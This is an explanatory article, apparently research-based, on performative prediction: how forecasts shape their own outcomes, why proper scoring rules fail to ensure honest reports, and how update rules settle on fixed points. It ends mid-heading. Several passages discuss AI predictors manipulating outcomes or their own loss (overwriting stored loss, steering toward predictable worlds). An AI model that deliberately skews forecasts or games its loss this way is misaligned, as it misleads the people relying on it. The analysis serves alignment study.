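# Self-fulfilling and performative effects in learning systems that update toward observed data

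## Predictions that change what they predict

A forecast that people act on can change the event it describes. Economists and sociologists have studied this effect since the 1920s, mostly in connection with prices, elections and bank failures. In machine learning it is called performative prediction. The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where a "performative utterance" does something instead of describing something, as a promise does (*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, 2026). *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a video site. A model predicts that a visitor will like a video, so the site displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. Any resulting click enters the data that engineers use to train the next model.

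Learning systems complicate self-fulfilling prediction because they update on outcomes that their own forecasts partly caused. Whether such a system ends up exploiting its influence, drifting along with it or ignoring it depends on how it updates.

### A forecast of a bank run

The standard example is a bank run. Merton (1948) coined the term in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, where he imagined a Last National Bank that is solvent in 1932 until a rumour of insolvency spreads. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queues alarm more depositors, and within two days the bank is insolvent. Merton called this a "reign of error" because the prophet can cite the bank's failure as proof of having been right from the start. By contrast, he noted, predictions about Halley's comet do not affect its orbit.

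Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, put a machine in the place of the rumour. A newspaper's AI system publishes a probability p that a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers use the number when they decide whether to withdraw. Run or no run is the outcome: what people observe after the prediction and use to score it or to train on. A response function f gives the probability f(p) of a run once the newspaper has announced p. In this example it is

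f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

A fixed point is a prediction that is right once announced, so that f(p) = p. This toy function has three, at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. If the newspaper announces 0.3, the probability of a run becomes 0.246, so the forecast was too high. If it announces 0.8, the probability becomes 0.821. For any announcement from 0 to 1, the resulting probability is within about eight percentage points of the forecast. The newspaper could therefore move the probability of a run to almost any level and still look like a decent forecaster.

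How good a forecaster it looks depends on the loss, a number that says how badly a prediction matched the outcome, lower being better. Take squared error: write 1 for a run and 0 for no run, and the loss is the square of the difference between that number and p. A forecast of 0.6 costs 0.16 if the run happens and 0.36 if it does not. If the true probability of a run is q, the expected loss works out as

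(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term is the event's uncertainty. As long as the forecast doesn't affect the event, the forecaster can't change that term and does best by reporting p = q. A scoring rule is proper if the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability. Squared error and the logarithmic score are both proper. With its sign reversed, the logarithmic score is the loss that developers use to train large language models, as Oesterheld and colleagues point out.

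All of this takes for granted that q stays put. Once the newspaper publishes, q becomes f(p), and the expected loss becomes

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

Now the second term also changes with the forecast. It is 0.09 at forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 but 0.24 at 0.6, although all three forecasts are exactly right. Honest reporting is therefore no longer guaranteed to earn the best expected score. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule (one under which the honest report is the only best report when forecasts don't affect outcomes), there are response functions with a single fixed point for which an inaccurate report earns a better expected score.

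### Self-fulfilling, self-defeating and disruptive predictions

A self-fulfilling prediction makes its own outcome more likely. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, tests for this by asking whether a different belief would have produced a different outcome. If a teacher expects a pupil to do well, teaches that pupil better and gets good results, the prophecy is self-fulfilling only if low expectations would have led to poor results. Records alone are rarely enough to establish this, because a gifted pupil and a well-taught one can get the same marks. Merton required the initial belief to be false, but Biggs allows it to be "false or arbitrary". The broader definition fits the newspaper example better, because forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 would each come true if the newspaper printed them.

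A self-fulfilling prediction can also have only one correct forecast, though. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models the effect of an announcement as a drift, in which the final probability is a weighted average of the announced figure and the probability that would have held without any announcement. Unless the announcement gets all the weight, the only fixed point is the probability without an announcement. The bank has three fixed points because its depositors react more strongly in the middle of the range, where raising the forecast by one percentage point raises the chance of a run by more than one.

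A self-defeating prediction makes its own outcome less likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention traffic services, where a forecast of an empty road draws drivers onto it and fills it. Merton mentioned this type in a footnote, as the "suicidal prophecy", and set it aside. A self-defeating forecast can still be right. If, in a made-up example, the chance of a jam is 0.9 minus 0.8 times the announced chance, then announcing 0 makes it 0.9, announcing 0.9 makes it 0.18, and announcing 0.5 makes it 0.5, so the last forecast is correct. Oesterheld and colleagues call every fixed point self-fulfilling, which would include this last forecast, even though raising the announced chance makes a jam less likely.

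A disruptive prediction breaks up a regularity that would have held without it. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* also models this effect, which it calls reversion, by moving the true probability closer to one half as the forecast becomes more extreme. Its motivating example is an election in which a near-certain forecast of victory keeps the favourite's supporters at home. If the favourite would have a 90% chance of winning without a forecast, the formula cuts that chance to about 64% after a published forecast of 90%, and to about 58% after a published forecast of 5%. The 90% forecast is self-defeating and the 5% forecast is partly self-fulfilling, but both make a predictable election close, so a prediction can make an outcome less predictable whether it moves the probability away from the forecast or toward it.

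### Whether a correct public forecast exists

Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast changes economic behaviour and thereby invalidates itself. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, writing about prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, writing about the effect of polls on elections, replied formally. They showed that a public prediction can come true even when people react to it. A correct public prediction always exists if the outcome stays within bounds and responds continuously to the announcement.

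The general proof uses Brouwer's fixed point theorem, but for a single probability school calculus is enough. Let g(p) = f(p) − p. Then g(0) = f(0), which cannot be negative, and g(1) = f(1) − 1, which cannot be positive. If f has no jumps, neither does g, so g must equal zero at some p from 0 to 1, and there f(p) = p. For the bank, g is 0.081 at p = 0 and −0.054 at p = 1, and it crosses zero three times in between.

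The 1954 result assumes that people's reactions vary continuously with the forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a stylised example from the Covid-19 pandemic in which they don't. Policy makers impose social distancing if the forecast puts the chance of many infections above one half, and distancing prevents the wave. A forecast above one half therefore leads to few infections, and a forecast of one half or less leads to many, so every forecast from 0 to 1 is wrong. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), some authors consider continuous reactions so unrealistic in social life that the 1954 result rarely applies. That seems about right for a single official with a cut-off, but too strong for a large public, where the reactions of thousands of people with different thresholds can add up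 to a fairly smooth response.

Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of exchange under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even for well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still maintained that at least one correct prediction exists "conceptually" in most self-defeating cases.

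To compute the correct prediction, a forecaster would have to know f, including how far the public will believe the announcement. Palacio-Vera (2023) notes in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that forecasters may never learn a correct prediction even when one exists. But in his model of a population where everyone copies what they expect others to do, as depositors do in a bank run, a forecaster whom everyone believes can make a correct public prediction even when no correct private one is possible.

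Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives an efficient way to find such forecasts from observed reactions, which the 1954 papers did not. His method does this without assuming continuity because the forecasts can be random and only have to agree with outcomes on average, across a chosen set of checks. This is a weaker requirement than a single number that comes true. In the Covid example, a forecaster who alternates at random between just under and just over one half will see a wave about half the time, so the averages agree even though each forecast is off by about a half. Perdomo also proves that forecasts can pass a very demanding set of such checks and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

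### Influence on the outcome and influence on later data

The newspaper's forecast about a bank affects that same bank. This is own-outcome influence, the effect of a prediction on the outcome used to score it. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) uses the established name "outcome performativity", meaning that the outcome depends causally on the prediction given for that particular case.

Later-data influence is the effect of a prediction on the outcomes used to score later predictions. Suppose a newspaper prints a system's forecast in March, and it frightens depositors across a region into moving their savings to two large banks. In June the same system has to forecast runs at the small banks that remain, and the March forecast has made that task easier or harder. One forecast can easily have both effects. The standard mathematical framework, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner survey, does not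 separate them. It has a single map from the model in use to the data that follow, with no record of which prediction affected which outcome.

That is convenient for theorems about retraining but unhelpful for arguments about what a learner will tend to do, because a well-known reassurance applies only to effects on later data. In the 2019 essay *Partial Agency*, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski considers a neural network that could accept a slightly worse answer on one question to make a later question much easier. He argues that ordinary supervised training (training on questions paired with correct answers) does little to encourage this, since the later success strengthens whatever parts of the network exploited the easy question and does not specially favour the parts that made it easy. Wei Dai, commenting on the essay, accepted the point about future questions but not the wider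 conclusion. He said training might still yield a model that manipulates the current answer or the current loss, such as a capable system that overwrites the loss stored in the computer's memory. A far more ordinary example is a bank forecast that influences depositors and so improves its own score on the same question.

### What a training step does

A model has many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a recipe that turns those numbers and an input into a prediction. In one training step, software computes a prediction, compares it with the outcome to get the loss, calculates which small change to each parameter would have lowered that loss, and makes the changes. If the loss is squared error and the only parameter is the forecast p itself, the step moves p part of the way toward the outcome, which makes it an averaging update. Suppose the newspaper's system gave 0.3 and the step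 covers a tenth of the distance. The next forecast in the same circumstances is 0.37 if the run happened and 0.27 if it didn't.

The calculation treats the outcome as a fixed number. The software computes how the loss would change if p were different and the outcome stayed the same, ignoring the possibility that a different p would have led to a different outcome. Treating a quantity as fixed even though the prediction affects it is called a stop-gradient (the gradient is the list of small changes that the step follows).

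The omission makes no difference when the data is already recorded. A model's predictions can't change a file of last century's bank failures, so the model can lower its loss only by describing the file better. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, suggest that such training might give a model a good picture of the world and a habit of matching its predictions to that picture, without teaching it to shape outcomes, because shaping outcomes doesn't lower the loss on data the model can't influence.

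When the newspaper publishes each forecast p, waits, and trains on what followed, the probability of a run becomes f(p). The forecast then affects the loss in two ways, because it is compared with the outcome and it also changes how likely a run is. A single averaging update still follows only the first effect, although the published forecasts have changed the outcomes it averages over. Any method that tries different forecasts and keeps those with the lowest loss will also respond to the second.

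Real systems often fall between these two arrangements. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a cycle in which a deployed model's predictions influence its environment and the changed environment supplies the data for retraining. The new model's predictions during training cannot change data that have already been recorded, but the old model's predictions may have influenced those data.

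### Three views of the learner

People expect different behaviour from such a system depending on how they describe its training. If training selects for low loss by any route, the system will tend toward predictions that make the world easier to predict as well as predictions that describe it better. If each update only moves the prediction toward the observed outcome, the system will follow outcomes, and if it settles, it will settle at a fixed point without comparing it with others. If training rewards accuracy over time, as reinforcement learning can, it may credit an early prediction with later gains and so favour predictions that make later outcomes easier to predict.

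These claims are about different procedures, so more than one can be true. Treutlein and Hudson show this in a single setting. Differentiating the score with the outcome held fixed leads to fixed points, whereas a policy gradient, a reinforcement learning method that adjusts the probability of each prediction according to the score it received, works toward the best expected score, taking into account the prediction's influence on the outcome.

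*Partial Agency* raises the general question of why a process that selects for a match between beliefs and reality produces learners that mostly change only their beliefs. A loss measures the mismatch between the two, so a learner could reduce it by changing either, and could do better by changing both. Demski's tentative answer was that learning needs repeated episodes with feedback on each, and that this favours one-sided optimisation by default. He left open how far supervised learning discourages strategic manipulation of the data, and whether anyone could turn his argument into a proof.

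## If the system minimises its loss

The simplest argument that a trained predictor will exploit its influence has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Training produces systems with low loss.
2. When people act on predictions, the loss depends on how well the predictions match the outcomes and also on which outcomes the predictions help to bring about.
3. So training produces systems whose predictions make outcomes easy to predict.

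Treutlein and Hudson give an alarming version of this argument in *Proper scoring rules don’t guarantee predicting fixed points*. They consider an oracle, an AI system that only makes predictions, and warn that the most predictable worlds are ones in which people are more likely to be dead or controlled by a misaligned AI. The argument applies equally to less capable systems, such as a forecaster that picks one number about one bank.

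The second premise is true of any forecast that influences its own outcome. A few small examples show that the conclusion follows if the system minimises its loss once people are using its predictions. The problem is in the first premise, where "low loss" can also mean low loss on the training data.

### Performative risk and the biased coin

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), who brought the subject into machine learning, defined the quantity that such a system would minimise. Let θ stand for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people use that model. The performative risk is the model's expected loss on those data:

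PR(θ) = expected value of ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ).

In ordinary supervised learning, the data distribution is fixed and θ appears only in the loss ℓ. Here θ also appears in the data distribution, so changing it changes both the predictions and the data. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. For a single forecast p under squared error, the performative risk is the newspaper's expected loss from the bank-run example, which simplifies to p² + (1 − 2p)f(p).

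Their first example is a biased coin. A visible feature makes heads more likely, and so does a confident forecast of heads. When the feature is present, the model announces a probability of 1/2 + θ, and the coin then lands heads with probability 1/2 + μ + εθ. The number μ is the feature's own effect and ε is the strength of the forecast's influence. (When the feature is absent everything is mirrored, so one case is enough.) The performative risk under squared error works out as

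PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²,

which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

When μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, the correct announcement is 75%, because heads then has probability 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.75. Its expected loss is 0.1875. The performative optimum is θ = 0.333, an announcement of 83.3%. Heads then comes up 76.7% of the time, and the expected loss is 0.1833. The announcement is wrong by almost seven percentage points, which adds 0.0044 to the loss. But the exaggeration makes the coin slightly more lopsided and so easier to predict, which subtracts 0.0086.

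A seven-point error lowers the loss by only about 2%, so a training process would need to measure loss precisely during deployment to detect the improvement.

### An example with three correct forecasts

The coin has only one fixed point. With several, the loss also determines which of them the minimiser prefers, if it settles near any of them. Consider the response function

f(p) = p − 2(p − 0.1)(p − 0.4)(p − 0.7),

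whose fixed points are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7.

| Announced probability | Resulting probability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.6% | 0.056 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.240 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.210 |
| 80% | 74.4% | 0.194 |
| 100% | 67.6% | 0.324 |

The system minimises its loss by announcing a forecast of 0. The event then happens 5.6% of the time, so the forecast is false, but its loss is lower than that of any of the three correct forecasts. With the bank-run function, the loss-minimising forecast is that a run is certain, which produces a run 94.6% of the time at an expected loss of 0.054. A forecast of 10% would have been correct and would have left the bank fairly safe, but its expected loss is 0.09.

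Using the logarithmic score changes the announced probability, but it still doesn't match how often the event happens. Announcing 0 for an event that can happen gives an infinite expected loss under this score, so in the three-fixed-point example the minimiser announces about 3%. The event then happens a little over 6% of the time.

### Self-defeating and disruptive forecasts

A loss minimiser can also understate the chance of heads. Suppose the coin reacts against the forecast, with μ still 0.2 but ε = −0.2. The correct announcement is now 66.7%, but the loss is lowest at an announcement of 64.3%, when heads comes up 67.1% of the time. Understating lowers the loss because a more confident forecast would push the coin back toward even odds.

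The effect is stronger for the disruptive election forecast, where a confident prediction keeps the favourite's supporters at home. The function f(p) = 0.5 + 1.6p(1 − p) reproduces the figures given earlier for a favourite who would have a 90% chance without a forecast. The correct announcement is 77.7%, with an expected loss of 0.173. The loss is lowest, at 0.156, when the system announces about 70%, and the favourite then wins about 83% of the time. A system that minimised its loss in use would therefore make the election more predictable by avoiding part of the disruption that a correct forecast causes, but it would give voters a less accurate forecast.

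One equation covers all these cases. Let f′(p) be the slope of the response function, meaning how many percentage points the true probability moves when the forecast moves by one. Under squared error, any loss-minimising forecast strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies

p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − 1/2).

The left side is the error in the forecast. If people respond in the direction of the forecast, the slope is positive and the minimiser overstates the outcome it forecasts as more likely. If they respond against it, the slope is negative and the minimiser understates that outcome. For the first coin, the slope is 0.2 and the forecast is 0.333 above one half, so the error is 0.2 × 0.333 = 0.067.

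### Why proper scoring rules don't prevent it

Squared error and the logarithmic score are both proper, but properness only guarantees that a correct report scores best in expectation when the probability is fixed. The probability of an event under a public forecast p is f(p), which depends on the forecast. Properness does not guarantee that a correct report of one probability scores better than a slightly wrong report of another, more predictable one. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* showed that proper rules can reward manipulation under particular response functions, and Oesterheld and colleagues later generalised the result.

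Under a proper rule, the expected score of a correct forecast is a convex function of the forecast, so its graph bends upward. Among several fixed points, a strictly proper rule therefore gives its best score to the lowest or the highest, never to one in between. In the example with fixed points at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, no strictly proper rule makes 0.4 the best. Whoever chooses the rule influences whether the system favours the low or the high end, perhaps without realising it.

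Their proof that a wrong forecast can score better than the only correct one starts with a world where every forecast is self-fulfilling, so f(p) = p. For any p* strictly between 0 and 1, some other forecast has a better expected score, because the scoring rule is strictly proper. If the outcome probabilities then shift slightly toward p*, p* becomes the only fixed point. The other forecast is now slightly wrong, but its expected score has hardly changed, so it still scores better than p*. With p* = 0.6 and a slope of 0.95, the event happens 98% of the time after a forecast of 100%, which gives that forecast an expected squared error of 0.02, compared with 0.24 for the correct forecast of 60%.

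Such a steep response is unusual, but Oesterheld and colleagues prove a more general result. If f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth response functions, the chance that the best forecast is a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 is zero. In the equation for squared error, the left side is zero at a correct forecast, so the right side must be zero too. That requires either a forecast of exactly one half or a response that is flat at that point, and a randomly drawn smooth function has probability zero of meeting either condition at a fixed point. The theorem covers only whether there is an error, not its size, so the error could still be far too small to matter.

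### How large the errors get

The size of the error depends mainly on the slope of f. For a yes-or-no event under squared error, the bound that Oesterheld and colleagues prove is half the steepest slope. If a one-point change in the forecast never moves the true probability by more than 0.2 points, the minimiser's forecast is off by at most 10 percentage points and is at most 12.5 points from the single fixed point. For the same slope, the logarithmic score has a tighter error bound of about 4.5 points.

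In Oesterheld and colleagues' simulations with linear response functions, the bound for squared error is as tight as possible for slopes up to one half. At a slope of one half, if the fixed point is 51%, the minimiser announces 100% and the event happens 75.5% of the time. For steeper slopes the worst error shrinks again, because people follow the forecast so closely that almost any announcement comes nearly true. The forecast can still move further from the fixed point, and someone who checked only its accuracy would see little wrong. Oesterheld and colleagues construct a response function whose only fixed point is at 80% but for which the best forecast is near zero, and they prove that there is no useful limit on this distance as the slope approaches one.

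They also simulated forecasts over five outcomes, using 1,000 randomly generated linear response functions, and 948 of the runs finished within the two-minute limit. The error, measured as the straight-line distance between the announced and actual distributions, averaged 0.100 and was above 0.138 in a quarter of the runs. The average distance from the fixed point was 0.152. The error correlated somewhat more strongly with the location of the fixed point (0.41) than with the strength of the influence (0.31).

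These averages describe worlds in which forecasts strongly affect their outcomes. The fitted regression implies an average influence of about 0.56 on a scale comparable to the slope, and few published forecasts move their outcomes by more than half a point for every point announced. The same theory predicts errors close to zero for a weather site or a minor election poll. A credit score that sets the borrower's interest rate, or a central bank's forecast, may have more influence.

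### Changing the scoring rule

If the error depends on the scoring rule as well as on f, a designer might pick a rule that makes it small. This works in principle for yes-or-no events. Given a limit on the slope of f, Oesterheld and colleagues construct proper scoring rules under which the best forecast is as close to correct as the designer likes. The rules are exponential, so the stakes rise steeply from one end of the probability range to the other, and the incentive to be accurate outweighs the benefit of influencing the outcome.

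An exponential rule that keeps errors below one percentage point for slopes up to one half penalises the same small misreport about 4,000 times as heavily when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half. A model trained on such a rule would probably learn to forecast well in one part of the range and badly in another. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this kind of guarantee has the same imbalance, which grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. The exponential rule also still favours one fixed point over another. In the example with three correct forecasts, a steep enough exponential rule leads to an announcement near 70%, and its mirror image leads to one near 10%.

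The construction fails with three or more outcomes. No proper rule can keep the error arbitrarily small for every response function with a given limit on its slope. When that limit is small, the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to it. With several outcomes, a forecaster can misreport in a direction that barely worsens the score under the rule, while the outcome moves in a different direction that improves it. This separation isn't possible with two outcomes, because the forecast is a single probability that can only go up or down.

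Forecasting each option separately doesn't fix the problem with proper scoring rules either. In the Covid example, a forecaster could state the chance of a wave with social distancing and the chance without it. The announcement then affects which policy the government adopts but not what happens under each policy, so correct forecasts exist. But *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* shows that classical proper rules still fail to elicit them, and gives a general impossibility result. For example, a forecaster scored only on the adopted policy could improve its score by persuading the government to adopt whichever policy has the more predictable result. A designer therefore has to change something besides how a single forecast is scored, for instance by scoring several forecasters jointly.

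### Algorithms that do minimise performative risk

The analysis so far assumes a minimiser that knows f and picks the best p. An actual algorithm has to learn how outcomes respond to p, and outcomes from a single model don't contain that information.

Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, introduced performative gradient descent (PerfGD), which they describe as the first algorithm proven to converge to the performative optimum. The slope of the performative risk has two parts. Ordinary training already computes the part that comes from changing the model while the data stay the same. PerfGD also estimates the part that comes from the data changing in response to the model, and adds it to the first.

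In the coin example, two deployments are enough to estimate the slope. A forecast of 70% produces heads 74% of the time, and a forecast of 75% produces heads 75% of the time. The outcome rose by one percentage point when the forecast rose by five, so the estimated slope is 0.2. At 75%, the first part of the gradient is zero because the forecast matches the outcome, so ordinary training would stop there. The second part is −0.1, so a higher forecast would lower the loss. PerfGD therefore raises the forecast to 83.3%, where the two parts cancel.

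In general, the method's user must know the form of the data distribution, such as a bell curve or a mixture of bell curves, although the algorithm can estimate the distribution's parameters from samples. The algorithm must also have tried enough different models to estimate how those parameters change with the model. Izzo and colleagues require at least as many past deployments as the model has parameters. This requirement is easy to meet for a coin with one parameter, but it makes the method infeasible in this form for a neural network with billions of parameters.

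*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proposes learning how the data respond to deployed models before optimising. The method assumes that deploying a model shifts the data in proportion to the model's parameters. In the first stage, it deploys randomly chosen models, records the data that follow, and estimates the shift by least squares. It also deploys a model with all parameters set to zero to observe the data without any shift. In the second stage, it searches for the best model, using the estimated shift to simulate the reactions. The first stage is in effect an experiment on the population, because people are subject to the random models while it runs.

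A developer can avoid this assumption about the form of the response by using methods that perturb the model slightly, observe the loss and move in whichever direction reduced it, but these need far more data. In a simulation of a bank scoring loan applicants who adjust their finances to look creditworthy, the two-stage method converged after a few thousand samples, while the perturbation method had not fully converged after a million. When Miller and colleagues made the applicants' reactions very strong, they couldn't get useful accuracy from the perturbation method even after extensive tuning. The comparison somewhat favours the two-stage method, because the simulated applicants react in exactly the proportional way it assumes.

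Even an algorithm that follows the true slope of the performative risk may not reach the optimum, since the risk can have several local minima. In the example with three correct forecasts, a search by small steps that starts anywhere above about 49% ends near 80%, where the loss is 0.194, although the loss at zero is 0.056. Miller and colleagues showed that, under certain conditions on how the data shift, the performative risk has only one local minimum if the model's influence is at most half the strength below which earlier work guarantees that retraining converges. For the coin, this lower limit is ε = 1/2. They also showed that when the influence is between the two thresholds, retraining can settle on the model with the highest performative risk.

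Two of their other examples show that a system can minimise its loss by reducing the scatter in outcomes, whether or not it predicts the average correctly. In one, the average outcome equals the model's prediction, but the scatter around it grows with the prediction. Every model is then right on average, and the one with the lowest risk predicts zero, because that removes the scatter. In the other, the prediction affects only the scatter and not the average μ. The optimum there is μ/(1 + ε²), so with ε = 1 the lowest-risk model predicts half the true average, because a smaller prediction reduces the scatter.

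Later methods relax some assumptions but keep the basic requirement. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model*, extended PerfGD to populations that take time to adapt, where the data depend on past models as well as the current one. *When Predictions Shape Reality* describes RPPerfGD, which estimates the slope better by using a push-forward model, a formula that turns data from before deployment into data from after it. It also covers methods that learn the population's reaction as a cause of the shift, and ProFL, an algorithm that trains across many separate data holders and tolerates contaminated data. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) says that PerfGD needs either the probability density of the data for each model or a push-forward model. Ordinary retraining has neither. It uses samples collected after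 each shift, which don't show how the data would change under a different model, so it can reach only a performatively stable point.

Optimality is also harder to verify than stability. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* explains that a developer can confirm that a model is stable by checking that it is the best fit to the data it produced. To confirm that it is optimal, the developer must compare it with every other possible model, each on the data that model would have produced. If the developer can accurately simulate how the data would respond to each model, the comparison requires only computing time. Otherwise, the developer has to deploy models to see what data they produce.

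### The objection from data already gathered

Ordinary training searches for parameters that fit data already collected. Even if an earlier model influenced those data, the search doesn't measure how each candidate would have performed if people had been using it.

Suppose the current model announces 75% for the coin and the developer records a large number of tosses, of which 75% are heads. On these data, the expected squared error is 0.1944 for an announcement of 83.3% and 0.1875 for 75%, so training rejects 83.3%, the performative optimum. In use, 83.3% would have the lower error, at 0.1833 against 0.1875, but the developer can't learn this from the data because nobody announced 83.3% while they were being collected. In the example with three correct forecasts, data gathered under an announcement of 10% likewise make 0 look worse than 10%, at 0.10 against 0.09.

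So the first premise is true if it means low loss on the training data, but the conclusion follows only if it means low loss in use. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish the two in their notation. Their decoupled performative risk is the expected loss of one model on the data that another model produces. Supervised training lowers this risk by changing the first model while the second stays fixed. Performative risk is the special case in which both are the same model, so they change together. Lowering the decoupled risk through training can raise, lower or leave unchanged the performative risk.

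Developers usually add a penalty for complexity so that a model doesn't merely memorise its data. Training is then no longer a plain search for the lowest loss, but the argument still fails, because the penalty narrows the choice of models and gives the search no information about what any of them would do to the world. The argument also fails if the whole cycle is repeated, because each new data file is fixed while a model is trained on it. In the coin example, repetition leads to the correct 75%.

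The argument applies again when somebody selects models by their results in use. A company might run one model with an announced forecast of 75% and another with 83.3%, each for a different group of users, and keep the one with the lower squared error on live outcomes. With enough outcomes it will keep the second, and it may think it has chosen the more accurate forecaster. The difference in loss is so small that it would take about 29,000 outcomes per model to reach two standard errors. For announcements of 10% and 0 in the example with three correct forecasts, about 400 outcomes per model are enough, because the reduction in loss is eight times as large.

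Live comparisons of this kind are the clearest way for an ordinary developer to minimise performative risk without intending to. The same could happen if a model had learned how people respond and searched on its own for announcements that lead to low loss, but lower loss on recorded data does not by itself show that training has produced such a model.

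## If each update moves the prediction toward what was observed

Most developers collect outcomes and train on them, and never compare rival forecasts in live use. Each training step moves the forecast toward what happened. A system trained this way can settle only on a forecast that is correct after it is announced, even if an incorrect one would have a lower loss. Whether it settles at all depends on how strongly people respond to its forecasts. If several forecasts would be correct, the starting point usually determines which one the system reaches.

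### The averaging update

The averaging update follows from squared error, (y − p)², where the outcome y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If y stays fixed, the slope of this loss as p changes is −2(y − p). A training step moves p a little way down that slope. If the step is η times the slope, where η is the learning rate, the new forecast is p + 2η(y − p). With a standing for 2η, this is

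p + a(y − p).

The same expression equals (1 − a)p + ay, a weighted average of the old forecast and the outcome.

The slope of the logarithmic loss, −(y − p)/(p(1 − p)), contains the same factor, y − p. Each step therefore still goes toward the outcome, but the steps are longer when the forecast is near 0 or 1. Many neural networks output the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), instead of p. A training step then adds η(y − p) to the log-odds.

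Once people respond to the forecast, the event happens with probability f(p). The average value of y is therefore f(p), and the average step is

a(f(p) − p).

On average, the forecast p rises if it is below f(p), the probability it brings about, and falls if it is above. It stops moving on average only at a fixed point, where f(p) = p. Treutlein and Hudson derive the same result for smooth proper scoring rules in general, where the average step is f(p) − p times a factor that depends on the rule, such as 1/(p(1 − p)) for the logarithmic score.

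Individual outcomes still move the forecast when it is correct. At the biased coin's correct forecast of 75%, with a = 0.1, heads moves the forecast to 77.5% and tails moves it to 67.5%. Heads comes up three times as often, so the moves cancel on average, but the forecast keeps varying around 75% with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. With a = 0.01, the standard deviation is about 3.4 points. A developer who wants the forecast to settle has to shrink the steps over time or average many outcomes before each step.

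### The derivative inside and outside the average

The averaging update and loss minimisation differ in the order of two operations, taking an average over outcomes and taking a slope. Training takes the slope of the loss for each outcome and then averages. Under squared error this gives

average of the slopes = 2(p − f(p)).

To minimise the loss in use, a system would have to average first and then take the slope of the result:

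slope of the average = 2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p).

PerfGD estimates the extra term, which comes from the public's response. When p rises by a small amount, the event becomes more likely by f′(p) times that amount. Each time this makes the event happen when it otherwise wouldn't have, the loss changes from p² to (1 − p)², a difference of 1 − 2p. The averaging update lacks this term, so it stays at 75% for the coin, while PerfGD continues to 83.3%.

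Leaving out the extra term is equivalent to applying a stop-gradient to the outcome. Machine-learning libraries have a function for this, called "stop_gradient" or "detach", which returns a number unchanged but makes its slope zero in the gradient calculation. A developer who trains on published forecasts doesn't need to call it, because the depositors or voters reacted outside the computer and the software receives only a recorded 0 or 1, with no formula to differentiate.

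More data doesn't restore the missing term. Treutlein and Hudson show that the slope computed from a single live outcome, or from a batch, equals on average the slope taken inside the average. They also analyse a version of Stuart Armstrong's 2018 "backwards-facing oracle" that trains on its average loss over all past predictions. If its predictions converge, they converge to a fixed point.

The situation can be modeled as a game in which one player chooses the forecast p to match the probability q, and the other sets q equal to f(p). If each takes the other's choice as given, the equilibria are exactly the fixed points of f. If the forecaster instead moves first and anticipates the reply, its best move is the performative optimum.

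### Which fixed points attract the forecast

A forecast can rest at any fixed point, but it may not return there after a small disturbance. Let e be its distance from the fixed point. Close to that point, f changes by f′ times e, so the average update turns e into

(1 − a(1 − f′)) × e.

The distance shrinks if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which gives the condition for local stability:

0 < a(1 − f′(p)) < 2.

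The left-hand inequality requires a slope below 1. With a steeper slope, a forecast one point too high raises the true probability by more than one point, so the next update moves the forecast even higher. The right-hand inequality limits the step size. This limit matters most when people react against the forecast, because the slope is then negative, so outcomes overcorrect and a large step overshoots.

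The disruptive election forecast comes close to that limit. Its fixed point is 77.7%, where the slope is about −0.89. Suppose the pollster collects enough outcomes in similar elections to measure f(p) accurately, then replaces the old forecast with f(p) (a = 1). Starting from 90%, the forecasts run 64.4%, 86.7%, 68.5%, 84.5%, and approach 77.7% slowly. If the pollster instead moves halfway to f(p) each time, the first two forecasts after 90% are 77.2% and 77.7%.

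Treutlein and Hudson prove that when steps are small enough, a slope below 1 is sufficient for a forecast that starts near the fixed point to converge to it. If each update instead replaces the forecast entirely with the observed outcome, the slope must also be above −1. Small steps can therefore make a self-defeating forecast converge, but they can't do so where people react to a one-point rise in the forecast by raising the outcome more than one point.

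### The starting point selects the outcome

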